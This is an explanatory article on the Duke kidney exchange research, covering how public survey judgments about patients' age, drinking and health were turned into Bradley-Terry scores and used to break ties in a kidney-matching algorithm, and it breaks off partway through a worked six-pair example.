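# The Duke kidney exchange project: building people's moral judgments into an algorithm

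## What is a kidney exchange, and why did the Duke team study one?

The Duke kidney exchange project is a line of research on how to build people's moral judgments into a computer program. It began in 2015. Its members include computer scientists, philosophers and a neuroscientist, and most of them worked at Duke University in North Carolina. Their test case was the kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which of two patients should get a kidney. They turned the answers into a score for each kind of patient and used the scores to break ties in a simulated exchange. They offered this work (the kidney study) as a proof of concept and advised against using its scores in a real exchange.

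### Swapping donors

People whose kidneys fail need dialysis or a transplant, and a transplant is generally better for them. The kidney can come from a living or deceased donor, and kidneys from living donors last longer. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that, for Americans aged 65 or over, five-year survival of the transplanted kidney was 79.8% with a living donor and 66.1% with a deceased donor. For recipients aged 18 to 34, the figures were 89.9% and 82.5%.

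Many patients who need a kidney know someone willing to donate one, but their body would reject it. Often this is because their blood types are incompatible. A type O donor can give to anyone, a type A donor to patients of type A or AB, a type B donor to patients of type B or AB, and a type AB donor only to AB patients. Type O patients have the fewest options because they can accept only a type O kidney. A patient's antibodies can also rule out a donor. The percentage of donors they rule out is called the calculated panel reactive antibody, or CPRA. A patient with a CPRA of 98% can accept a kidney from only about 2% of donors.

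According to UC Davis Health's *Paired Exchange*, the patient in an incompatible pair used to have to wait for a kidney from someone who had died. In an exchange, two such pairs may be able to help each other, with each donor giving a kidney to the other donor's patient.

The kidney study illustrates the idea with three patient-donor pairs. Each donor will give a kidney only if their own patient receives one.

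| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but pairs 1 and 3 cannot swap with each other because each has a type A donor and a type B patient. Whichever swap takes place, two people get kidneys and one type B patient goes without. Neither blood type nor the aim of doing as many transplants as possible determines which one. In standard matching software, the outcome depends on details of how the program searches for a solution, so it is effectively arbitrary. Suppose the patient in pair 1 is 30 and the patient in pair 3 is 70. Some people would say that age should break the tie, and the kidney study concerns ties of this kind.

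Computer scientists draw the pool of pairs as a graph. Each pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. A swap is a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, in which each patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. A matching is a set of swaps in which no pair appears twice, since no donor gives two kidneys.

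Cycles have to be short because hospitals do all the operations at nearly the same time. Otherwise, a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. A cycle of ten pairs would mean twenty operations at once, so exchanges usually set the limit at two, three or four pairs. The kidney study grew out of Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017). Freedman reports that raising the limit from two pairs to three allows many more transplants, while raising it further adds few.

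Chains avoid this limit. A chain starts with an altruistic donor who has no patient of their own. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, that pair's donor gives to the patient in the next, and so on. Patients in a chain normally receive a kidney before their own donor gives one, or on the same day. If someone backs out, the next pair loses the kidney it expected but still has a donor to trade. Hospitals can therefore spread the operations over weeks, and the national exchange in the United States doesn't limit a chain's length.

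A kidney exchange differs from the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors, which is far bigger. The American list had 143,982 adult candidates in 2024, according to Lentine and colleagues; 3,743 people left it that year because they died, and another 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant. When a kidney arrives for the list, the allocation rules rank the candidates, mainly by how long their kidneys have been failing. An exchange has no single queue. Patients bring their own donors, so a patient's chances depend partly on how useful that donor is to other patients, and the exchange has to choose a whole set of swaps. Each patient who finds a kidney through an exchange also shortens the waiting list for everyone else. Exchanges accounted for a fifth of American adult living-donor kidney transplants in 2021, according to *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*, a case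 report. The Duke surveys blurred the distinction between exchanges and the waiting list. As the appendices to Freedman's thesis show, they described a waiting list to participants, and the researchers then applied the answers to an exchange.

### Who set the priorities

Most working exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, and their software looks for the matching with the largest total. Written out, the value of a matching M is

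u(M) = Σ wₑ, summed over every transplant e in M.

If every weight is 1, this counts transplants. Any other weights favour some patients over others, and somebody has to choose them.

In the United States committees made it. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the national exchange for the country's Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), used a table of "priority points" that dated from 2006. In August 2015 its kidney committee asked for public comment on a new table. Woodbury and Stewart, in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, set out both versions. The main entries were these:

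| What earns the points | Table in use in 2015 | Proposed table |
|---|---|---|
| Any match | 100 | 100 |
| Patient has previously donated an organ | 150 | 150 |
| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 | 100 |
| Patient's CPRA is 80% or more | 125 | 125 to 2,000, rising with CPRA |
| No mismatch on the main tissue antigens | 200 | 10 |
| Patient's blood type | none | 0 (AB) to 100 (O) |
| Blood type of the patient's own donor | none | 0 (O) to 500 (AB) |
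| Patient's own donor gave a kidney, but the patient received none | none | 1,000,000 |

Some of the entries are medical, and others, not shown in the table above, are logistical, such as points for a patient and donor at the same hospital. But some are moral weights. Extra points for people who once donated an organ reward a good deed, points for children favour the young, and points for patients who are compatible with few donors are a matter of fairness.

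Points for special features could also outweigh the number of patients helped. Under the 2015 table, a three-way swap with no special features earned 300 points, while a two-way swap in which one patient was a previous donor earned 350. If the exchange could do only one of them, it would have chosen the two-way swap. The kidney study used its scores more cautiously, only to choose among matchings that already gave kidneys to as many patients as possible.

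The revision shows how such committees worked. A subcommittee met from 2013 with technical advisers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. A survey about barriers to taking part drew replies from 543 of 1,350 transplant professionals. UNOS staff then re-ran 136 past match runs under 24 different point schemes. The steeper scale for CPRA raised matches for patients with a CPRA of 100% from 22 to 35, while total matches fell from 856 to 844. The staff thought the total would recover over time, because finding kidneys for the hardest cases would keep those patients from building up in the pool. The share of child candidates with a match fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but much of the drop came from one child who appeared in several of the runs, and the committee expected the true effect to be small. It went ahead because it judged that more chances for patients whom almost no donor suits were worth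 a possible small loss for children.

Freedman and colleagues describe exchange weights as often opaque and as set ad hoc by committees. That criticism is about half right for this revision. Anyone could read the proposal, and it reports in detail how each change would affect match rates, but it gives much less explanation of why a given claim deserves a given number of points. The group discussed the 150 points for previous donors and decided to keep them, and the proposal's main comment on their size is that previous donors would still rank above certain other groups.

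The subcommittee had also considered a more radical option, in which software would learn the points from data to serve goals set by a committee. The idea came from work by the computer scientists John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm, and Sandholm had written the exchange's matching algorithm. The subcommittee put it off, partly because it needed more time to weigh the benefits and drawbacks and partly because nobody had yet worked out how to explain such a system to patients in plain policy language. Dickerson later co-wrote the kidney study with four others.

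The OPTN board approved the new points in December 2015, but they didn't take effect until 24 October 2019, according to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). American patients were still being matched under the old table when the Duke team ran its surveys, from autumn 2016 to summer 2017.

### How the project began

The first money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Its AI safety grants drew on donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2015 it gave $200,000 to a project led by Vincent Conitzer, a Duke computer scientist who was also a professor of economics and of philosophy. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes most AI systems for deciding by consequences alone, when people also care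 about rights, roles, motives and past actions such as promises. The team planned to identify these features through moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning, then weigh them against each other using game theory and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The team also hoped that people could compare their own judgments with the system's and notice where partiality or inattention had misled them.

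Conitzer led the work with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, and Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist. The project did not focus on kidneys at first. *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016), a profile from September of that year, describes three strands of work. In one, the team tried to predict how people would rate the wrongness of an act on a five-point scale, and its best program was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another, the team asked people which decisions they would hand to a computer, and assigning donated kidneys was one of the examples. The third strand was game theory.

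The kidney surveys started that autumn. Rachel Freedman, a computer science undergraduate, wrote her honours thesis about them, with Conitzer as research adviser. The thesis, dated May 2017, already contains both surveys, the scores and the altered matching program. In 2018, Freedman and colleagues presented a paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, that added simulations of how the scores would affect patients. In December 2018 they submitted a longer version to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which published it online in March 2020. By then Freedman had moved to the University of California, Berkeley.

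Duke supported the work through Bass Connections, a programme that puts students and faculty on joint research teams. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* lists students of computer science, philosophy, statistics and mathematics, along with Dickerson from the University of Maryland, and describes the kidney algorithm as one of three subprojects. The team that followed described kidney exchanges as its pilot study. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave a further $205,147 for a project that Schaich Borg directed from July 2018 to August 2020. The foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* presents moral algorithms as aids to human judgment, with people still involved in decisions, whereas the 2015 grant had described advanced future systems that would make moral judgments and act on them.

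### Rules from above, examples from below

Writers on machine morality, such as Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, commonly distinguish two ways of getting ethics into a computer. In a top-down approach, a programmer supplies a moral theory and the relevant facts, and the machine derives what to do. Freedman and colleagues see two problems with this. First, ethicists disagree about which theory is right, so any choice looks arbitrary. Second, the theories are too vague to program, give conflicting instructions, or go badly wrong when applied literally. For example, a machine following the rule "minimize harm" could favor a world without people, since such a world contains no harm to people.

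In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of human judgment without using a theory, somewhat as a child does. It can fail on cases unlike the examples, because it may have learned a surface feature that happened to predict people's answers but is irrelevant to the new case. Even when its answers are right, it may be unable to give reasons for them, which makes mistakes hard to catch. It will also copy any prejudices in the examples.

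The team published its research programme before the kidney results. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) observed that AI had advanced through general theories. A better method for maximising expected utility, for example, helps in every application. Moral decision making has no comparable theory, and the obvious fallback is to write separate rules for each case. They proposed two ways to develop a more general approach.

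One approach extends game theory, the mathematics of decisions among several parties with different interests. The main example is the trust game. Player 1 has $100 and may give any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that amount and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part to player 1. If player 1 gives $50, player 2 receives $150, and if player 2 returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125. Textbook analysis predicts that a selfish player 2 will return nothing and that player 1, expecting this, will give nothing. In practice, people in both roles usually give some money.

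Conitzer and colleagues think that treating the players as altruistic, by adding a term for the other player's welfare, misses the point, because what player 2 owes depends on what player 1 has just done. Keeping the whole $150 is a betrayal, and no fixed degree of concern for others captures that. To account for this, an earlier method by Conitzer and two co-authors first solves the game for selfish players. It then alters player 2's preferences so that he wants player 1 to end up with at least what she could have had in that solution, provided he does no worse himself, and solves the game again. The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened. Game trees also leave out some things that people care about. If a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another, the tree looks the same on both sides, although many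 people see a large difference between killing and letting die. The proposed fix is to label one option at each decision as the passive one.

The other route is machine learning. Researchers describe each dilemma as a list of morally relevant features, ask people what would be right, and train a program to predict the answers. The 2017 paper uses kidney allocation as one example, with features such as the urgency of the patient's need and the chance of rejection. Conitzer and colleagues admit that even in this case it is hard to know when the list is complete, since it might or might not matter that a patient once gave a lot of money to medical research.

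Combining many people's judgments may give a better result than any one person's, because mistakes that differ from person to person may cancel out. This is the reply to the objection that a machine trained on human judgments can be no better than the humans. But combining judgments doesn't correct mistakes that nearly everyone shares, as Conitzer knew. In the 2016 profile, he says that the same tests a hundred years earlier would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a century from now may be appalled by how we treat animals. In his January 2017 slides on the paper, he raises a separate worry about what a system should do when it predicts that people will disagree.

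The kidney study followed the machine-learning route. The 2017 paper had looked to philosophy and psychology for the features, but the kidney study asked the public for them before asking which patients people would choose. Freedman's thesis called this a bottom-up method. In the journal version, Freedman and colleagues called it a hybrid, because the list of acceptable features works as a small piece of top-down theory. The procedure was essentially the same, but the new name reflects a real effect of restricting the features. A program that never receives a patient's race cannot learn to use it directly, and when the program favours one patient over another, anyone can see which features made the difference. Freedman and colleagues concede that subtler bias can still enter through the remaining features.

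Researchers who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, call the broader idea value learning. It means inferring what people value from their judgments or behaviour so that a machine can act on it. Freedman's thesis describes the steps as collecting responses to moral dilemmas, using machine learning to approximate the values behind them, and encoding the result in an algorithm. Her introduction discusses the possibility of a superintelligent machine with goals unrelated to human ones, including the stock example of a system that turns the planet into paperclips, and presents learned values as a possible safeguard. In the 2016 profile, Conitzer said rogue AI would not be a threat for a long time and talked instead about the moral choices that ordinary software was already making.

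Kidney exchange suited both of them. The stakes were real, and software was already making the matches in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Only a few facts about a patient were relevant, at least compared with most moral problems, which kept the surveys manageable. The survey answers could also be built into the software, which already used weights set by committees.

Freedman and colleagues mention cases in which a machine must decide because time is short, as when a car is about to crash, or because each decision is too minor to need a person's attention, as when choosing which advertisement to show. A kidney exchange needs a computer because there are too many possible swaps for people to search by hand. In 2015, the national exchange had about 260 patients in each run, and 260 pairs could in principle form 5.8 million three-way swaps. Incompatibility rules out most of those,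 but someone still has to find the best set of swaps that do not overlap. With three-way swaps allowed, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works for every large pool. People cannot do the search themselves and add their moral judgment at the end, so they have to put that judgment into the program beforehand.

At the same time, researchers at MIT were collecting public judgments about self-driving car crashes through a website called the Moral Machine. Freedman's thesis treats that work as the closest to its own. But a national kidney exchange needs one policy for everyone in the pool, including people who would have chosen differently, while carmakers or even drivers might each choose their own.

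## How were people's moral judgments collected and turned into scores?

The Duke team ran two online surveys. In the first, people said which facts about a patient should count when a kidney becomes available. In the second, a new group chose between patients who differed in those facts. Both groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Which facts should count

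For the first survey, Freedman and colleagues paid 100 people $0.85 each. They read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a new policy for it. Each participant then listed four attributes of patients that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The team left the question open so that its own ideas would not shape the list.

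Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded attributes that the national exchange's algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept only categories that more people wanted in than out. These were the counts:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
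| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Health behaviour covers things people seem to control, such as diet and drug use. General health covers conditions that seem involuntary and are unrelated to kidney disease, such as cancer. Expected future means life expectancy and quality of life after the operation. Race is missing because most participants thought it should not count. The team used only the first three categories in the next survey, cutting the list where mentions fell sharply, from 44 to 18.

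These numbers show what came to mind in about nine minutes, which can differ a lot from what people would accept. Freedman and colleagues make this point, suggesting that perhaps 30 of the participants would have agreed that a criminal record should count if asked directly. People who are thinking about health policy may not think of crime. Participants could also give only four answers, so anyone who accepted six attributes had to leave two out.

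The count for age is also inflated, because the question gave age as an example. The team wanted an example that would steer people towards specific facts about individual patients. It hoped age would do little to skew the results, because people had often mentioned it in informal trials and allocation policy already partly considered it. The second reason seems inconsistent with the decision to discard other attributes already in use. Still, age would probably have made the list anyway, since it would have ranked above dependents with only a quarter of its 80 mentions.

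The project's philosophers, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, later proposed a remedy for the recall problem in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They suggest that researchers tidy the list of features that participants supply, add others that ethicists consider relevant, and then ask new participants about each one directly. They report early results from such a survey, in which almost everyone agreed that age and current health should count, and most people said the same of drinking, smoking and drug abuse before the diagnosis. These results support the three categories in the kidney study.

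The direct questions also revealed views that people had not given in answer to the open question. Almost everyone accepted life expectancy and quality of life after a transplant as considerations, although only eight people in the first survey had mentioned anything similar. Dependents and criminal records were controversial. Most participants in the first survey had not mentioned dependents, and the mentions leaned in favour, by 18 to five.

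### Choosing between two patients

The team could have asked people how much weight each attribute deserves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain why it didn't: people seem to be better at saying which features matter than at saying how much they matter when they conflict. So the second survey used pairwise comparisons, questions that ask which of two described patients should get the kidney. For this the team needed concrete patients, and it gave each attribute two values:

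| Attribute | Value the team expected people to prefer | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 years old (Y, young) | 70 years old (O, old) |
| Drinking | 1 alcoholic drink per month (R, rare) | 5 alcoholic drinks per day (F, frequent) |
| Health | No other major health problems (H, healthy) | Skin cancer in remission (C, cancer) |

The drinking took place before the patient's diagnosis, because patients who drink afterwards cannot join the waiting list. Three attributes with two values each make eight possible patients, or profiles, each identified by a three-letter code. For example, YRH is a 30-year-old who rarely drank and is otherwise healthy, and OFC is a 70-year-old who drank heavily and has had skin cancer.

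The eight profiles form 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants was paid $1.00 to judge every pair, in random order, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. Participants imagined that they were responsible for one kidney and had to give it to one of the two patients, identified only by initials. Half saw each pair with the patients' positions on the screen reversed, so that any habit of picking the upper patient would roughly cancel out. The average participant finished in seven minutes, or about 15 seconds per choice. The fastest took a minute and a half, or about three seconds per choice.

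The table gives the share of comparisons that each profile won:

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Health | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRH | 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% |
| YRC | 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| YFH | 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% |
| ORH | 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% |
| YFC | 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 43.5% |
| ORC | 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% |
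| OFH | 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% |
| OFC | 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6.4% |

Age made the most difference. Averaged over the table, young patients won 69% of their comparisons and old patients 31%, a gap of 39 points. The gap was 32 points for drinking and 18 for cancer. This matches the order in which people had named the three categories in the first survey. But the 70-year-old with no other drawback did better overall than the 30-year-old with two.

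Freedman and colleagues note that YRC did better than YFH, and ORC better than OFH, and infer that people gave more weight to behaviour than to general health. They add that the pattern may not hold for other examples, such as drinking soda or a skin cancer that is not in remission. This caution is needed because the participants had named broad categories and the researchers chose the examples. Five drinks a day is a lot of alcohol, while skin cancer in remission may be minor or serious. The participants had no doctor to tell them which, and the team says that people who set real priorities should have expert advice on this.

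Using only two values per attribute also leaves out most real cases. The answers show that people favour a patient of 30 over one of 70, but not whether anyone would favour a patient of 50 over one of 55, or at what point drinking begins to count against someone. Freedman and colleagues concede in one of their 2018 papers that a real system would have to deal with many other ages. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, sketch a question with finer differences, in which a 34-year-old with two dependents who has three drinks a day competes with a 46-year-old with one dependent who never drank.

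The answers also don't show why people chose as they did. Someone might pass over a heavy drinker because they blame the patient for kidney disease that drinking can contribute to, or because they expect the new kidney to fail sooner. Someone who prefers the younger patient may care about age itself or about the years of life the kidney will add. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg raise both questions and propose experiments to separate the motives, for instance by varying life expectancy independently of age.

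Another weakness is that most of the questions posed no dilemma. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient was at least as good as the other on every attribute, according to the preferences the team expected people to have. Participants with those preferences had to weigh one consideration against another in only the remaining nine pairs. In a later interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), the researchers again began with open-ended questions about what should and should not count, but then used just three pairs and chose the attributes so that each pair presented a genuine conflict.

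The easy pairs provide a rough check on participants' attention and on the team's expectations. YRH had no drawbacks, yet it lost 6% of its comparisons. Some of those answers may have been slips, and others may reflect a considered view, such as that an older or sicker patient has less time to wait. The model described below treats slips and considered views alike.

### Who answered

Freedman and colleagues describe both groups as very diverse. Ages ranged from 22 to 64 in the first and from 19 to 70 in the second. Both groups ranged politically from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative", and in education from people who had not finished high school to people with doctorates. The samples could still have been very lopsided, because these ranges don't show how many people fell at each point. The average age in the second survey was 37, much closer to the age of the young patients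 than to that of the old ones, and no participant in either survey was older than the 70-year-old patients. If people tend to favour patients like themselves, the survey would exaggerate the public's preference for the young.

The journal article acknowledges that the participants may not represent the general population, and *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) calls them "assuredly not representative of society in general".

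Freedman and colleagues would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the priorities for a real exchange. They leave open how much say each group should have. They remark that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much it matters that a patient has small children. Skorburg and colleagues planned to ask both experts and laypeople the questions, partly to find out where doctors and hospital administrators differ from patients and the wider community.

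### From choices to scores

To turn the answers into numbers, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a match between two players. Every player has a positive score p, and the chance that player i beats player j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A player whose score is three times the opponent's should therefore win three matches out of four. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the software the team used, applies the model to baseball teams, statistics journals and fighting lizards. AI developers also use it to train language models, based on people's comparisons of the language models' answers. In the kidney study, the players are the eight profiles, and a profile wins a match when a participant gives it the kidney.

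The software looks for the scores that make the actual answers most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with two profiles and two people, one of whom picks the first profile while the other picks the second. Under the model, the chance of those two answers is p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂)². This is highest, at one quarter, when the two scores are equal. If one score were double the other, it would fall to two ninths. Equal scores are therefore the best estimate, as one would expect from a split vote.

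The journal article works through a case with three patients, a, b and c. For each pair, 100 people say who should get the kidney. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, since doubling every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a's score can be set at 1. The best fit then gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. The scores lead to these predictions:

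| Comparison | Actual share | Calculation | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63% | 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57) | 64% |
| a over c | 72% | 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.40) | 71% |
| b over c | 58% | 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) | 59% |

The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable scores have to fit three percentages. In the model, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Those odds are 63 to 37, or 1.70, and 58 to 42, or 1.38. Their product is 2.35, so a should beat c 70% of the time. People chose a over c 72% of the time, and the fit spreads that small mismatch over all three pairs.

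With the real answers, and with YRH set at 1, the scores were 0.236 for YRC, 0.103 for YFH, 0.070 for ORH, 0.036 for YFC, 0.024 for ORC, 0.011 for OFH and 0.003 for OFC. Dividing 0.236 by the sum of 0.236 and 0.103 gives 0.70, so about 70% of choices between YRC and YFH should favour the light drinker who has had cancer over the heavy drinker who hasn't.

The published papers give each profile's overall record but not the result for each pair. The scores can fill that gap with estimates. For the nine pairs that posed a conflict, the formula gives:

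| Favoured patient | Other patient | Predicted share for the favoured patient |
|---|---|---|
| YRC | OFH | 95% |
| YFH | ORC | 81% |
| YRC | ORH | 77% |
| YFC | OFH | 76% |
| YRC | YFH | 70% |
| ORC | OFH | 68% |
| ORH | YFC | 66% |
| YFC | ORC | 60% |
| YFH | ORH | 60% |

The closest choices were between a younger patient who drank more and an older patient who drank less. About four in ten people would choose a 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker. Each question had 289 answers, which gives a 60% share a margin of error of about six points. If the real shares were near these predictions, even the closest results were probably not due to chance in who took the survey. But the close results do show substantial disagreement, which a single list of scores hides.

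The scores reflect how consistently people chose one patient over another. YRH scores more than four times as high as YRC because people rarely passed over YRH, but Freedman and colleagues say this doesn't make saving a YRH patient four times as important. If the moral difference between two patients is small but obvious, people may nearly always choose the same one, and the model would then give the two very different scores.

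The scores are also less precise than they look. Freedman and colleagues print some of them to nine decimal places and give no margins of error. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* explains that the standard method assumes all comparisons are independent. But each person in the survey gave 28 answers, and someone who cares a lot about age will have repeatedly favoured the young. The 8,092 comparisons therefore carry less information than 8,092 answers from different people would.

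### Scores built from attributes

The team fitted the model in two ways. The direct fit gives every profile a score of its own and takes no account of what the profiles have in common. It produced the scores above, and the team used them in its simulations. The attribute-based fit instead estimates one effect for each attribute and builds all eight scores from those three effects. In the form that the software uses, the equation is

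log pᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + β₃xᵢ₃ + Uᵢ.

Here each x stands for one attribute of profile i. It is 0 if the patient has the value that the team expected people to prefer and 1 otherwise. Each β is the effect of the corresponding attribute, and Uᵢ allows a profile to do better or worse than its attributes predict. The papers describe the score as a sum of effects, but the manual shows that the sum gives the logarithm of the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so, leaving Uᵢ aside, each drawback cuts a patient's score to a fixed fraction of what it would otherwise be, whatever other drawbacks the patient has.

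The attribute-based fit would be far more practical for a longer list of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 profiles and 523,776 pairs, too many for any participant to work through. The fit would need only ten effects, which researchers could estimate from a sample of the pairs.

However, the published attribute-based scores seem to be matched to the wrong profiles. The same column appears in the 2018 conference papers and the 2020 journal article. The last column below shows the scores after swapping YRC with YFH, ORH with YFC, and ORC with OFH.

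| Profile | Direct score | Attribute-based score as printed | Attribute-based score rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YRH | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| YRC | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| YFH | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| ORH | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| YFC | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| ORC | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| OFH | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| OFC | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The problem is visible in the score for YFC, a patient with two drawbacks, heavy drinking and cancer. That score should equal the score for heavy drinking alone multiplied by the score for cancer alone. One of those scores is 0.132 and the other is 0.291, so their product is 0.038. But the published table lists 0.089 for YFC and 0.038 for ORH, a patient with one drawback. After the rearrangement, the score for every profile with two or three drawbacks equals the product of its single-drawback scores, to all eight decimal places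 in the table.

Multiplication alone can't show which of the three fractions belongs to which attribute, but the profiles' original numbering suggests an answer. Freedman lists them from 1 to 8 as YRH, YFH, YRC, YFC, ORH, OFH, ORC and OFC. Matching the printed column to that list, from top to bottom, gives the rearranged scores. Most likely, someone sorted the table's rows by popularity but left this one column in the order of the profile numbers. The rearranged scores also rank the profiles in the same order as the direct scores and the survey's win rates. This explanation is based on calculations from the published numbers, and the authors may have a different one.

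The error did not affect the rest of the study, because the simulations used the direct scores. Those are listed beside the correct profiles. When put back into the formula, they give average win rates of 94.0% for YRH and 76.8% for YRC, which match the survey. But a reader who relied on the printed attribute-based column would conclude that people minded cancer in remission more than heavy drinking, and that they would rather save YFC than ORH. The survey found the opposite in both cases.

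In the rearranged version, being 70 instead of 30 cuts a patient's score to 9% of what it would otherwise be. Heavy drinking cuts it to 13% and cancer in remission to 29%. These fixed fractions appear to be only approximate, because among patients without cancer, heavy drinking cuts the direct score to 10% for a 30-year-old but to 16% for a 70-year-old. Perhaps YRH, the profile with no drawbacks, was such an easy choice that its lead over the other profiles was larger than fixed fractions would produce.

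### From a waiting list to an exchange

Both surveys described a waiting list, and participants in the second had only one kidney to give, whereas an exchange algorithm chooses a whole set of swaps. Participants had not said whether two YRH patients should come before three YFH patients, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores to determine how many people get kidneys, and used them only to break ties. But a tie can also be between two groups of patients, and the survey had no questions about groups.

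The change of setting could also affect people's judgments in other ways. In an exchange, every patient's donor gives up a kidney in return, and some people might think this gives all patients an equal claim, whatever their age or habits. Others might want to help patients whose blood type makes them hard to match. The survey gave respondents no reason to consider either point, and Freedman and colleagues don't argue that answers about a waiting list carry over to an exchange. This matters little for a proof of concept, but it would be a good reason to run new surveys before using such scores on real patients.

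In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection to asking people to choose between patients, and cite the kidney study as an example. They argue that a rule for choosing patients is a means to an end, and that people should instead say what they want the whole system to achieve. They trace this distinction between means and ends to earlier work on kidney exchange by Dickerson and by Sandholm, who is a co-author of the 2026 paper.

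They tried their alternative on heart transplants. Participants each answered about 40 questions, choosing between overall outcomes that differed in measures such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. The researchers used a program to learn how much weight each person gave to each goal, then combined the weights and searched for the allocation policy that scored highest under them. By that score, the current American policy achieved 66% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have achieved, and the new policy 95%.

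Their objection is strongest when people choose a patient to serve some further goal. If participants preferred 30-year-olds because they wanted each kidney to add as many years of life as possible, it would make sense to ask about years of life and let a program work out which patients to favour. But some people may think a heavy drinker has a weaker claim to a kidney even if the transplant would add just as many years. Researchers who asked about overall results would miss that view unless they had thought to include it among the goals, whereas people can act on it when choosing between two patients.

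## How did the scores enter the matching algorithm, and what did they change?

Freedman and colleagues split the matching into two steps so that the scores would only break ties. The first step finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney from the day's pool, and the second uses the scores to choose among the matchings that reach that number.

### The two steps

Each step is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. The software gives every permitted cycle or chain c an unknown x(c), which is 1 if the exchange goes ahead with c and 0 if it doesn't. The first step ignores everything about the patients except medical compatibility:

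maximise Σ n(c) · x(c),

so that, for every pair v, the sum of x(c) over the cycles and chains containing v is at most 1.

Here n(c) is the number of pairs in c, and the condition stops any pair from taking part in two swaps at once. The maximum is Q. The second step keeps the condition and adds another:

maximise Σ s(c) · x(c),

so that, in addition, Σ n(c) · x(c) is at least Q.

Here s(c) is the sum of the Bradley-Terry scores of the patients in c. No matching can include more than Q pairs, so the new condition leaves only the matchings with exactly Q, and the algorithm chooses the one with the highest total score.

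The first step was already standard. As Freedman describes in her thesis, Abraham, Blum and Sandholm had developed a way to solve it for large pools, where there are too many cycles to consider at once. Their program starts with a small selection of cycles and lets each x(c) take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. It adds more cycles until the solution is right for the whole pool, then searches for the best whole-number solution.

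A pool of six patient-donor pairs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose blood type is the only obstacle to a transplant, except that the patient in pair 1 has antibodies against their own donor.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Patient's profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | ORH | 0.070 |
| 2 | O | A | YRC | 0.236 |
| 3 | A | AB | OFH | 0.011 |
| 4 | O | B | YFH | 0.103 |
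| 5 | B | AB | YFC | 0.036 |
| 6 | O | AB | YRH | 1.000 |

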